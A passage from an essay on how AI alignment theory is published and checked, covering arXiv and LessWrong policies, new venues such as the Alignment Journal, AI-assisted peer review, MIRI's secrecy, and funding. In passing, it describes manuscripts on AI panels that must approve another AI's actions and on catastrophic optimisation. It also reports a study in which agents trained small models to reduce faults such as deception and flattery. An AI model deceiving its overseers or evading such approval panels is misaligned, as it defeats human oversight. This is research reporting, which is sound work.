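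Two later changes restrict who can post to arXiv. Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, even if they have a university email address. This is a larger obstacle for an independent researcher who knows no academics than for a doctoral student. In May, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Thomas Dietterich, chair of the computer science section, had said that authors who submit unchecked text from a language model could be banned for a year, and that their later papers would have to pass peer review before being posted. According to the CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or instructions that the model left in the text.

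That standard catches carelessness. A false lemma with genuine references would pass, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Machine-written posts

LessWrong's 2025 rules on AI-assisted writing, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, required established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of such text and to vouch for all of it. The moderators later admitted that they had enforced these rules very inconsistently on existing users. In March 2026 they replaced most of them with the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*.

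Authors must now put "LLM output" in a visibly separate block that names the model. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and human-written text that a model substantially revised. It excludes computer code, text that a model only lightly edited, and human-written text whose arguments the author developed with a model's help. Software scores the text outside the labelled blocks and automatically rejects posts that look too machine-written, now including those by established users. A newcomer's post is unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of labelled blocks.

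The moderators argue that readers treat a post as testimony. If a reader asks an author why he is so confident of a claim, it doesn't help to hear that he didn't write the sentence and isn't confident after all. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts, because he dictates drafts, has a model tidy them and then edits the result. The moderators answered that those posts were fine and that none would have triggered the detector. But one moderator said he had been surprised by how badly people, including users with high karma, judge whether they stand behind text that a model has edited.

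AI agents may post without a human collaborator only to share information that few people know and that they believe, after careful consideration, would substantially improve humanity's prospects if published.

The testimony argument applies more strongly to some theoretical work than to the rest. When a theorist writes that a definition seems to capture the right concept, the reader is relying on the theorist's judgement, and the same sentence from a model is worth much less. A reader can verify a proof no matter who wrote it, but a model can produce plausible proofs far faster than the few people who left comments in 2025 can read them. A proof in a language such as Lean presumably counts as code, so an author could include a machine-written one without a label and let a computer check each step. Someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the post.

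## Peer-reviewed venues and the Alignment Journal

A theorist who wants an expert to check a proof, and not just whoever happens to read the post, can submit it to a journal or conference. Theorists have done this for years, but mostly at venues that exist for some other subject:

| Kind of venue | Alignment theory that it accepted |
|---|---|
| Machine learning conference | Turner and colleagues' theorems on power-seeking (NeurIPS); Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocols (ICML) |
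| Logic journal | Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem (*Journal of Symbolic Logic*) |
| Decision theory journal | Oesterheld's program that simulates its opponent (*Theory and Decision*) |
| Conference on rationality and knowledge | Garrabrant and colleagues' short account of logical induction (TARK, 2017) |
| Philosophy journal | Levinstein and Soares on functional decision theory (*The Journal of Philosophy*) |
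| Workshop | Soares and colleagues on corrigibility |

### What each kind of venue rewards

Critch's theorem is about the lengths of proofs, so a logician can check it and find it interesting without having any opinion about AI. Acceptance by a logic journal is good evidence that outsiders value the result, but weaker evidence that it helps with alignment, because the referee doesn't need to consider that question. The same is true of acceptance at a game theory meeting. A theorist whose result matters only for alignment probably can't expect much interest from logicians or game theorists.

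Philosophy journals expect authors to engage closely with the existing debate, as the different outcomes of the two papers on functional decision theory suggest. A newer open-access journal, Philosophy of AI, welcomes analytic work on AI from ethics to theoretical philosophy. Workshops accept unfinished work more readily. The 2015 corrigibility paper mainly describes proposals that fail, which would be hard to publish in a venue where reviewers look for solutions.

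Machine learning conferences have the most readers and the most crowded review process. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track that year, accepted 24.52% of them, and had 20,518 reviewers. If each paper gets three reviews, the average reviewer must write about three at once. This affects the quality of review, according to the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026). The journal publishes the papers of an annual conference, whose organisers had to assign all the reviewers at once and so chose them by availability, "not necessarily expertise". In October 2026 it began accepting papers year-round so that editors could look for reviewers who knew the topic.

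Poorly matched reviewers are a particular problem for theory. A reviewer from a neighbouring area can often tell whether an experiment has a sensible control group, but can't quickly check a proof in unfamiliar mathematics. Both conference papers in the table used models that many computer scientists already knew, finite environments with rewards in one and classes of computational problems in the other. Researchers in agent foundations, however, often have to introduce new objects before they can prove anything about them.

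The AAAI conference, a large general meeting on AI, added a special track on alignment in 2025. AAAI (2025) published the track's papers as a separate 586-page issue of its proceedings. If the papers average nine pages, there are about 65 of them. The issue lists them all under one heading, without separating theorems from experiments, so its length doesn't show how much of the work is theoretical.

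### ILIAD and ODYSSEY

Alignment theorists have also organised their own meetings. ILIAD announced a conference with a mathematical focus for summer 2024, with Garrabrant, Wentworth, Kosoy and Tom Everitt among the speakers. About 120 people came to Berkeley, where anyone could propose and lead a session. ILIAD also planned tracks on particular subjects, including Everitt's on causal models of agents and Wentworth's "How It All Fits Together". Bringing these people together was useful in itself because the field is split among small groups.

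The organisers then published nine workshop papers as proceedings. ILIAD (2025) reports that this took more than eight months, which the organisers called silly. They had asked each submitting author to review two randomly chosen papers, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and applying a consistent standard was harder than expected. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and were satisfied with the overall quality.

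The organisers also explained why they thought the field needed such a publication. Some academics consider alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers find academics slow, incremental and unable to abandon failed approaches. The organisers saw substantial truth in many of these complaints. They noted that a conference followed by a journal had helped game theory and cybernetics develop, and they hoped to do the same for alignment.

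Their second conference, ODYSSEY, took place in August 2025. ILIAD (2025) promised peer review and offered a featured talk to authors whose papers were provisionally accepted. The organisers aimed to finish reviewing within two months. This time they offered reviewers $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for writing a "reviewer abstract" for an accepted paper. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so the cost per paper, including the abstract, was roughly $850. Before paying or surveying the reviewers, the organisers noticed that first reports had arrived promptly but replies after the conference were slow. The difference might be due to paying only for the first report, or to the conference deadline.

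A reviewer abstract appears beside the author's own and helps readers decide whether to read the paper. Reviewers were asked to name specific deficiencies instead of giving verdicts such as "weak". One reviewer abstract covers *Communication & Trust*, in which Demski asks when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would want to rewrite itself. He proves that in certain fair decision problems, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if it trusts itself to follow its own advice, and he gives conditions under which that trust is justified.

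Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed the paper, thought its more significant contribution might be a formal definition of a "fair" problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had used this notion to argue that functional agents do better than their rivals, so an agreed definition might help settle which theories deserve credit. But Herrmann warned that the theorems need strong assumptions, that readers looking for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", and that Demski tailored the framework to updateless theory, which limits its use for comparing that theory with others. The paper builds on earlier work, responding to proofs from earlier in 2025 whose assumptions Demski found too strong and using formal tools that Critch and Garrabrant had developed for other purposes.

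Two other examples are just as specific. An anonymous reviewer called Dunbar and Aaronson's result on wide neural networks a "fairly straightforward extension of known results" but explained why it was still useful. Rif Saurous reviewed a model by Aryeh Brill in which general abilities appear suddenly once a network is large enough. He pointed out that nothing in the model is learned, and that the paper does not explain why the abilities appear suddenly. The organisers chose these three examples to advertise the format, so they may be better than average.

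Authors can ask for changes to a reviewer abstract, and under the plan for the later journal they can withdraw the paper if nobody agrees to the changes. Readers will therefore never see the harshest abstracts. The organisers had feared disputes over wording at ODYSSEY, but they reported very few.

### The case for a new journal

The ODYSSEY proceedings were non-archival, meaning that authors remained free to publish the same paper elsewhere. In 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, with support from ILIAD, announced a permanent journal. The founders of the Alignment Journal argued that none of the existing options served alignment research well:

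- Traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature.
- Machine learning conferences favour short-term improvements in what systems can do over long-term understanding.
- Workshops have poor quality filters, cost a lot to attend, and don't provide a formal publication that would help an author's career.
- Forums are fast, but only the most popular posts reliably attract deep review by experts.

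The founders have an interest in finding fault with their competitors, but the evidence supports much of the list. The Reinforcement Learning Journal independently described the problems with conference reviewing, and a mistaken theorem about natural latents stayed on the Alignment Forum for weeks with only one outside commenter.

They chose a journal over a conference so that they could publish continuously, recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and spend their effort on reviewing rather than running an event. A conference can find reviewers more easily by having submitters review one another, but ILIAD had already run into problems with a small reviewer pool.

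### Who decides, and what they accept

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions at the Alignment Journal, and they decide by consensus until they adopt a formal system. They include Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the off-switch game, and Kosoy, who worked on infra-Bayesianism. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to lead the review of a paper, and the whole board considers appeals. Riedel and MacKinlay run operations as managing editors. Seven advisers, including Christiano, Irving and Marcus Hutter, give strategic advice but don't normally handle papers.

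These people understand the field much better than the professors who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. They also created a fair amount of it and will often know the authors personally. An adviser can serve as an ombudsman for complaints against editors, so that the person judging the complaint has no stake in it.

Under the journal's tentative review plan, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the author doesn't know who the reviewers are during the discussion. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. If it rejects the paper, the author may make the discussion public, with the reviewers still anonymous.

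To be in scope, a paper must make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem would qualify, and so would a protocol with an analysed guarantee or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome when they test or support such a claim. The editors then apply three criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
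|---|---|
| Correctness | Proofs are true, methods rigorous and arguments sound, and serious caveats are prominent, in the abstract if necessary |
| Insight | The paper improves principled understanding of intelligent systems, even if it is not strictly new |
| Value | For at least some alignment researchers, it is the most valuable thing to read now |

The editors say that a paper doesn't meet the value criterion just because it could be useful to someone at some time, and they suggest arXiv or a venue that requires only correctness for such papers. This reasonably protects readers' time, but often the best argument for foundational theory is that somebody may need it later. Shannon's game tree would have passed easily in 1950, but a sound theorem that nobody could yet use, like the quantilizer bound, might not.

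The Alignment Journal is more clearly open to negative results than most venues. Its editors ask for impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalisation that failed "for an articulable reason". Thornley's correction of the claims about coherence theorems would have fitted under refutations. Soares said no AI venue would publish a paper explaining what its authors used to be confused about, and a paper on a failed formalisation comes close to that. Publishing such papers could also give the field a record of abandoned approaches, which the forums lack.

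Editors will decline some kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers, including:

- reports of what researchers found inside a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of a model's capabilities or tendencies that bring no theoretical advance
- papers that mainly introduce a benchmark or dataset
- unprincipled training techniques that authors judge mainly by performance
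- work on attacks and defences that doesn't engage with theory
- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

It is unclear whether an editor would have accepted the field's founding documents, such as MIRI's 2014 agenda and *Embedded Agency*. An editor could accept either one if its conceptual contribution seemed strong enough, or otherwise decline it as an essay.

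Authors must also post a non-anonymous preprint on arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. A forum post doesn't count. The editors make exceptions for kinds of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow. Position papers may need this exception because arXiv now requires peer review before posting, while the journal requires the preprint before review.

Unlike the ODYSSEY proceedings, the journal is archival, so authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference. It will consider an expanded version of a conference paper only if the paper adds substantial material, such as new theoretical results. Adding proofs that the conference version left out isn't enough. The rule prevents authors from publishing one result twice, but it also means that theorists whose conference referees never saw the full proof can't use the journal just to get it checked.

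### Paying reviewers

The founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review, and gave one possible schedule as an illustration. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 for each page, excluding appendices. An excellent review would double that amount. There would be $100 for each week that the review came in before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, this gives:

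| | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, plus abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay, $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for excellence | – | $500 |
| Early submission | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

This schedule is a proposal. The journal's homepage promises that reviewers are paid, with a bonus for being early, but gives no amounts.

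The founders thought it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper for several experts to review it closely. For comparison, they estimated that a typical American research paper costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce, including salaries, and that open-access journals often charge $1,000 to $5,000 to publish one.

The founders acknowledged that paying reviewers could cause problems. Payment might weaken the sense of duty that makes people review for free, editors might favour their friends, and reviewers might resent an editor's judgement of their work. Other academics might also see the plan as a way of handing out charitable money within a small circle. Some people can't accept payment, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and foreign students on some visas. The founders proposed donating to a nonprofit of the reviewer's choice in these cases, but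 admitted that this is a much weaker incentive.

Excluding appendices is a problem for theory papers, which often state a theorem in the main text and prove it in an appendix. A reviewer would earn the same for a paper with 20 pages of exposition and 40 pages of appendix proofs as for one with the same exposition and no proofs. Checking the proofs, which most need it, would earn nothing extra unless the reviewer impressed the editor enough to get the doubled rate. The founders mention rules on "effective page length" as a remedy for long appendices but don't say how these would work.

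### The first submissions

The founders had hoped to take a few early submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They later began inviting selected authors and planned to open the journal to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October. At that point, the journal's homepage listed four manuscripts under review and no published articles.

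One of the four is Cifuentes's extension of the theorem that general agents contain world models. Another, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, is about a panel of AI reviewers that must approve another AI's proposed actions. Its main result gives the exact condition under which the panel protects a person even if no reviewer shares her values. Suppose she cares equally about money and safety, while one reviewer cares only about money and the other only about safety. If a plan passes only when both reviewers report that they prefer it to the default, she will also prefer any plan that passes. The paper extends this result to panels that tolerate some disapproval, and studies reviewers who vote strategically.

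*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives conditions under which an agent that passed an imperfect test of its values would still cause a catastrophe once it optimised hard enough. Its abstract recommends designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, so Taylor's 2015 idea is still being discussed, though this does not mean the paper builds on Taylor's proof. The fourth manuscript, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, reviews the limitations of more than twenty methods for controlling a superintelligent system. The founders had said they would list papers only after the editors' initial screening, so this one has presumably passed the rule against surveys without deep synthesis.

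The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. This proves little on the first day of open submissions, but journals often struggle to find reviewers. In a 2016 survey of journal editors, 75% said finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of the job. The homepage lets anyone nominate themselves as a reviewer. The founders defend this practice by pointing to *SciPost Physics*, a successful newer journal that publicly invites reports on its submissions. The drawback of listing papers publicly is that everyone can see when one is never published. The founders acknowledge that fear of public rejection might deter some authors, but say most of the feedback on this decision was positive.

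### What readers objected to

Several readers worried about machine-written papers. One argued that the incentive to submit worthless ones would grow with the journal's reputation, and that the founders should start developing a filter immediately. The founders replied that they never wanted to publish such papers and could reject them by hand at first, but that it was an open question how soon editors would need automated help. Another reader suggested that authors put down a deposit, which they would lose if reviewers judged their paper worthless. The founders liked the idea but foresaw trouble with university finance offices. They noted that *Quantum*, a physics journal that waives its fees for almost anyone who asks, doesn't seem to have been overrun.

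A reader who thinks the central questions in alignment are philosophical asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, including work whose author is still unsure what it means. The founders answered that they could review a subject well only if they had a good editor for it, and that a new technical journal could suffer from seeming even slightly unrigorous. They also conceded that a journal that excluded the work that mattered would be pointless. The scope they later published includes decision theory and moral philosophy, but the requirement that an argument be precise enough to be wrong still excludes the kind of work this reader meant. Such work will probably stay on the forums, where it doesn't need to be certified.

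Another reader questioned the journal's name because much of the theory in scope isn't about giving machines human values. This reader studied which systems would be harmless for other reasons. A related criticism was that the announcement seemed to address LessWrong's readers and might put off other academics. The founders said this was how they tended to talk and promised more conventional language. The point was small, but the journal depends on outside reviewers and shouldn't sound as if it is only for insiders.

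### What referees verify

Referees who read a proof closely can find gaps in it, as one did in MIRI's online learning paper in 2016. They are less likely to catch a mistake about what a correct theorem means. For example, Turner's later doubts about the power-seeking theorems concerned how training shapes an agent, not the proofs NeurIPS had accepted. People also misread the theorems behind coherence claims for years, although the proofs were standard. The Alignment Journal's rule about prominent caveats addresses such misinterpretations more directly than another check of the proofs would.

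Peer review is also only one form of checking, and it usually happens once. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for other forms in a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit, or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such a check runs from 0% to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common. If none of 30 papers cited one, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

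Four of the papers were about training models on human feedback, three about safety testing, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None was theoretical, so the result doesn't show how often theorists verify one another's work. Navaie also coded all the papers himself. He describes the pilot as indicative and is preparing a larger study with a second coder, but its four planned subject areas also leave out theory.

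Even for experiments, the pilot has the further limit that it misses replications done after publication. A paper that reports a new result normally appears before anyone else has had time to repeat it, so it can cite a replication only if its authors arranged one in advance. Navaie's count therefore measures how rarely authors do this. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations or remaining risks, though his criterion for this was easy to meet.

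A study of theory would need different markers. Replication means little for a proof, because any competent reader can go through the same steps. It matters whether someone has actually done this and said so, but published papers almost never record it, beyond thanking people for comments.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant such as Lean can record a proof reliably because it rejects any step that doesn't follow. This method suits the program games in *Math for AI safety*, whose players and moves have exact definitions. The first theorem on resampling natural latents was false, and its authors would have found this out before posting it if they had tried to prove it in Lean.

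Machine checking would have missed other mistakes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would have passed, but people could still have misread it. A proof assistant also couldn't have helped much with the 2022 heuristic estimator while some of its required properties remained informal. Writing a long proof in a form a computer can check also takes work, which authors may not think worthwhile for a definition they expect to change next month. The Alignment Journal requires proofs to be correct but doesn't ask authors for machine-checked versions.

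### AI systems as reviewers

Language models can read ordinary papers without translating them into a formal language, and conferences have begun to test the models as reviewers on a large scale. In a survey of these experiments, the founders of the Alignment Journal describe a pilot at the 2026 AAAI conference. All 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation. The run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

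Authors, reviewers and committee members then returned 5,834 survey responses. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points nobody had considered. They rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasizing minor issues and making technical errors. About 47% of reviewers said the AI caught problems that people would struggle to catch, 49% said it missed things people would have caught, and 13.8% said it changed their evaluation.

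These are opinions, and people who chose to answer may have had stronger feelings than the rest. The pilot's organisers also ran a more objective test, in which they used a language model to plant errors in 120 accepted papers, producing 783 altered versions. Their multi-stage reviewing system found a share of the errors 21 percentage points higher than a single prompt to a model did. Planted errors may be easier to spot than those that survive several drafts by a careful author, and the papers came from all over AI, so the test is at best indirect evidence of how well the system would check proofs in agent foundations.

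In 2025 ICLR, another machine learning conference, used an AI model to read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggest improvements to the reviewers, for example where a comment was vague or the paper had already answered it. ICLR reports that 26.6% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and that researchers preferred the revised version in 89% of blind comparisons. These results show whether reviews became clearer, but not whether reviewers became better at catching errors such as a false lemma.

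Rules on using AI differ between venues. In 2026, ICML let authors and reviewers choose between a complete ban and a policy that allowed AI for understanding a paper and polishing text, but not for judging the paper. The Alignment Journal intends to let authors and reviewers use any tools they like, but hold them responsible for the result. Its founders also want software that flags mistakes an editor can quickly confirm before the paper goes to reviewers. They may give reviewers a report from a commercial AI service, which costs about $30, but only after the reviewers have submitted their own, so that they don't simply follow the AI report. The founders know of no independent study that systematically compares these services with one another or with human reviewers.

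People in the AAAI pilot most often criticized the AI for judging novelty and significance poorly. AI may therefore help the Alignment Journal most with checking correctness and least with judging insight and value.

The founders are watching a different use of AI, proposed by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xu, in which an author and a reviewer who disagree each try to convince an AI arbitrator. This resembles the debate protocols, with people as the debaters and an AI as the judge. Allen-Zhu and Xu argue that judging a dispute after hearing both sides is easier than reviewing a paper from scratch. They tested the idea on a paper that ICLR had rejected, and claim that current models can follow such an exchange and identify factual errors in it. The founders think the approach is more promising for disputes about facts than about whether a result matters.

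## Secrecy, funding and careers

In November 2018, Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, the field's best-known theory group, announced that most of its new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result inside MIRI, where no journal could review it, unless they explicitly decided to release it. They would usually do so because they expected a specific benefit for safety. The policy made an exception for work that everyone on a project considered obviously fit to publish.

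### Why MIRI kept its results private

Soares thought MIRI had little time, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders is slow. He compared these ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

Soares also worried that a successful theory of alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Some discoveries carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so programmers know how large the rounding errors can be, but it doesn't make anything run faster. Machine learning, however, grew out of probability theory, even though probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself. Soares couldn't predict which of the two MIRI's results would resemble, so he preferred to delay publication.

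Soares and some colleagues noticed that this worry made them shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Soares does not compare what they produced at the retreats with what they produced elsewhere, so the evidence is limited to the researchers' own impressions.

He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and would give donors less information. He was less worried about failing to help outside researchers, since people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood them.

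Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent organisation of its kind to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because others could observe the consequences. A forum response, *On MIRI's new research directions*, found the policy sensible for a group that wanted only to make progress, but "a very bad strategy" for building a field. Donors who can't read a group's work can't tell hidden progress from no progress, but if they refuse to fund any hidden work, they also penalise honest groups that have found something dangerous.

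### What outsiders could learn

The main aim of MIRI's hidden programme was to find a transparent alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected this research to end soon. Two years later he and Yudkowsky had lost hope in it. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares didn't know whether the problem was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject, or the underlying theory. Some of his colleagues still hoped to rescue the programme.

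A failed approach helps other researchers only if they can find out why it failed. If the theory was wrong, they should avoid the approach, but if MIRI merely carried it out badly, they might try it again. The 2020 update describes no result from the programme that would let them tell which happened. Clark's experiment produced little data because the group running it kept most of the outcome private too.

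The difficulty is clearest with the test of closure. Soares said in 2018 that he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original tiling agents problem, in which a proof-based agent has to trust its successor. He was no longer spending much time on papers, so in a footnote he promised one only "soon. Or, at least, eventually". A correct solution would be among the strongest results in agent foundations. But the announcement includes no theorem or assumptions, and earlier ways around the Löbian obstacle all had drawbacks, so a reader can't tell how much of the problem he had solved.

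It is just as hard to tell whether researchers reused earlier results. Soares reported that strands of the research that had looked unrelated were beginning to connect, but the people doing the work might have had the same impression if they were making an elaborate mistake. Only colleagues who shared the work's premises could check it, and outsiders could not use it.

Secrecy also skews the public record. MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so its publications are a poor guide to its later years. The two public projects it found most interesting that year were infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. Cartesian frames drop the usual assumption that an agent has a fixed boundary with its environment, and derive the boundary from how one chooses to divide up a situation. Kosoy and Appel's public posts on infra-Bayesianism led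 to regret bounds and to introductions by other people. This doesn't prove that openness helped, because the hidden ideas may have been worse.

Researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research and a procedure for settling disputes about dangerous information. Under such a scheme, MIRI might have shown the tiling proof to one outside logician, who could then have said publicly whether it was correct.

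### Who has paid for theory

MIRI continued to receive funding despite its secrecy, at least at first. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Open Philanthropy supplied more than two thirds of that total, whereas in 2017 it had aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, an AI news site. The sum covers nonprofits, universities and individuals working on every side of the subject, so it is only an upper limit on what theory received from Coefficient.

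The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025, is one of the largest funds for independent safety research. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million and announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The institute states that the first round alone awarded more than £27 million. If so, the average grant was about £450,000, which would pay for a small theory group for a few years. The institute also funded part of ARC's work on random networks.

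Theory is one part of the Alignment Project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity among the project's fields. OpenAI committed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the project's £27 million. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences among the other backers.

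Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), supports more abstract mathematics. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams in its Safeguarded AI programme that work on formal verification and on category theory, which studies how mathematical structures fit together.

*Math for AI safety* lists four sources of grants for mathematicians who want to enter the field: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation and UK AISI. It also lists seven research institutes, including ARC and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley but not MIRI.

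### Do funders choose the problems?

When a few organisations supply most of the money, other donors have less reason to form their own opinions. The field lost an outside reviewer partly for this reason when Larks, who had reviewed AI safety organisations every year for six years, stopped. A small donor who supports an organisation that the big funders already back mostly frees the big funders' money for something else, and one who supports an organisation they have rejected has a high chance of being wrong. Larks also cited lack of time and conflicts of interest.

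Relying on a few funders is risky even when they choose their grants well. The FTX Future Fund began making large grants in 2022 and dissolved the same year, after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

The most direct complaints that funders steer research are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in one branch of the field to Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

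The evidence about theory is less direct. Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought agent foundations had less potential than other safety research, and the foundation set its 2016 grant accordingly. The Alignment Project's fields suit work on debate protocols, which already uses complexity theory, but someone working on updateless decision theory would probably have to present it as game theory. Fitting work into an established field may help results accumulate, since theorists have built on one another's work most reliably when they took their definition of success from a neighbouring discipline, but it is worse for questions that nobody has yet stated in any discipline's terms.

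OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects the Alignment Project selects. It also says it wants to support research that would matter even if today's dominant methods stop working, which was also the purpose of agent foundations. To show whether funders steer theory, someone would need to see the applications they rejected as well as the grants they made, and to know which ideas researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

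### A paper or a forum post

Academics have the simplest choice of where to publish, because universities hire and promote people for their papers. A forum post earns them little credit and may even count against them. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". He had written on LessWrong that some claims made there led established researchers to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but feel very sure of themselves. Academic theorists therefore have good reason to write for logicians or machine learning researchers and to choose problems those readers recognise. Even in machine learning, however, the attention a preprint gets on social media can matter more than its later acceptance at a conference.

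An employee of an AI company may need permission to publish either a paper or a post. One former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read drafts for unflattering implications. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be approved. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and later ran ARC, felt relatively well insulated from commercial pressure there, but thought this would be harder now. A theorem about idealised agents is probably easier to get approved than an experiment on the company's own model, because it reveals nothing about a product, but a proof that the company's favoured safety method can't work might not be.

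Independent researchers have the most to gain from posting because they depend on grants and on being hired by people who already read the forums. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his group Dovetail, said it was "so much easier" to judge someone he already knew. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in machine learning venues, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

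Many of them are also in a hurry. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. This is a strong objection for papers that measure what a current model does, but a weaker one for theorems, which stay true when the next model comes out. Independent theorists do sometimes write papers, as Cifuentes did at Dovetail when he extended the world-model theorem, and a paper gives outsiders something they know how to cite.

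Newcomers have to impress people quickly. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Applicants are safer choosing a problem on which they can show progress within weeks.

### Problems that come with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) showed how little time and computing progress can take once attempts at a problem can be scored. The study gave AI agents ten faults to reduce in small language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score. It then posted the result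 to a forum that the other agents could read, and tried again.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes on each of three to five public benchmarks. If the untrained model gets 0.4 on one benchmark and the trained model gets 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. If it closes only 8% on a second benchmark, the two combine as √(0.5 × 0.08), or 20%, instead of the ordinary average of 29%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so the agents had to improve on all of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

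The agents' top method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea raised the score without harming the model's other abilities. Two of the three researchers behind the study have ties to Anthropic, which makes the agents' model.

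An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processor that trained the models, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

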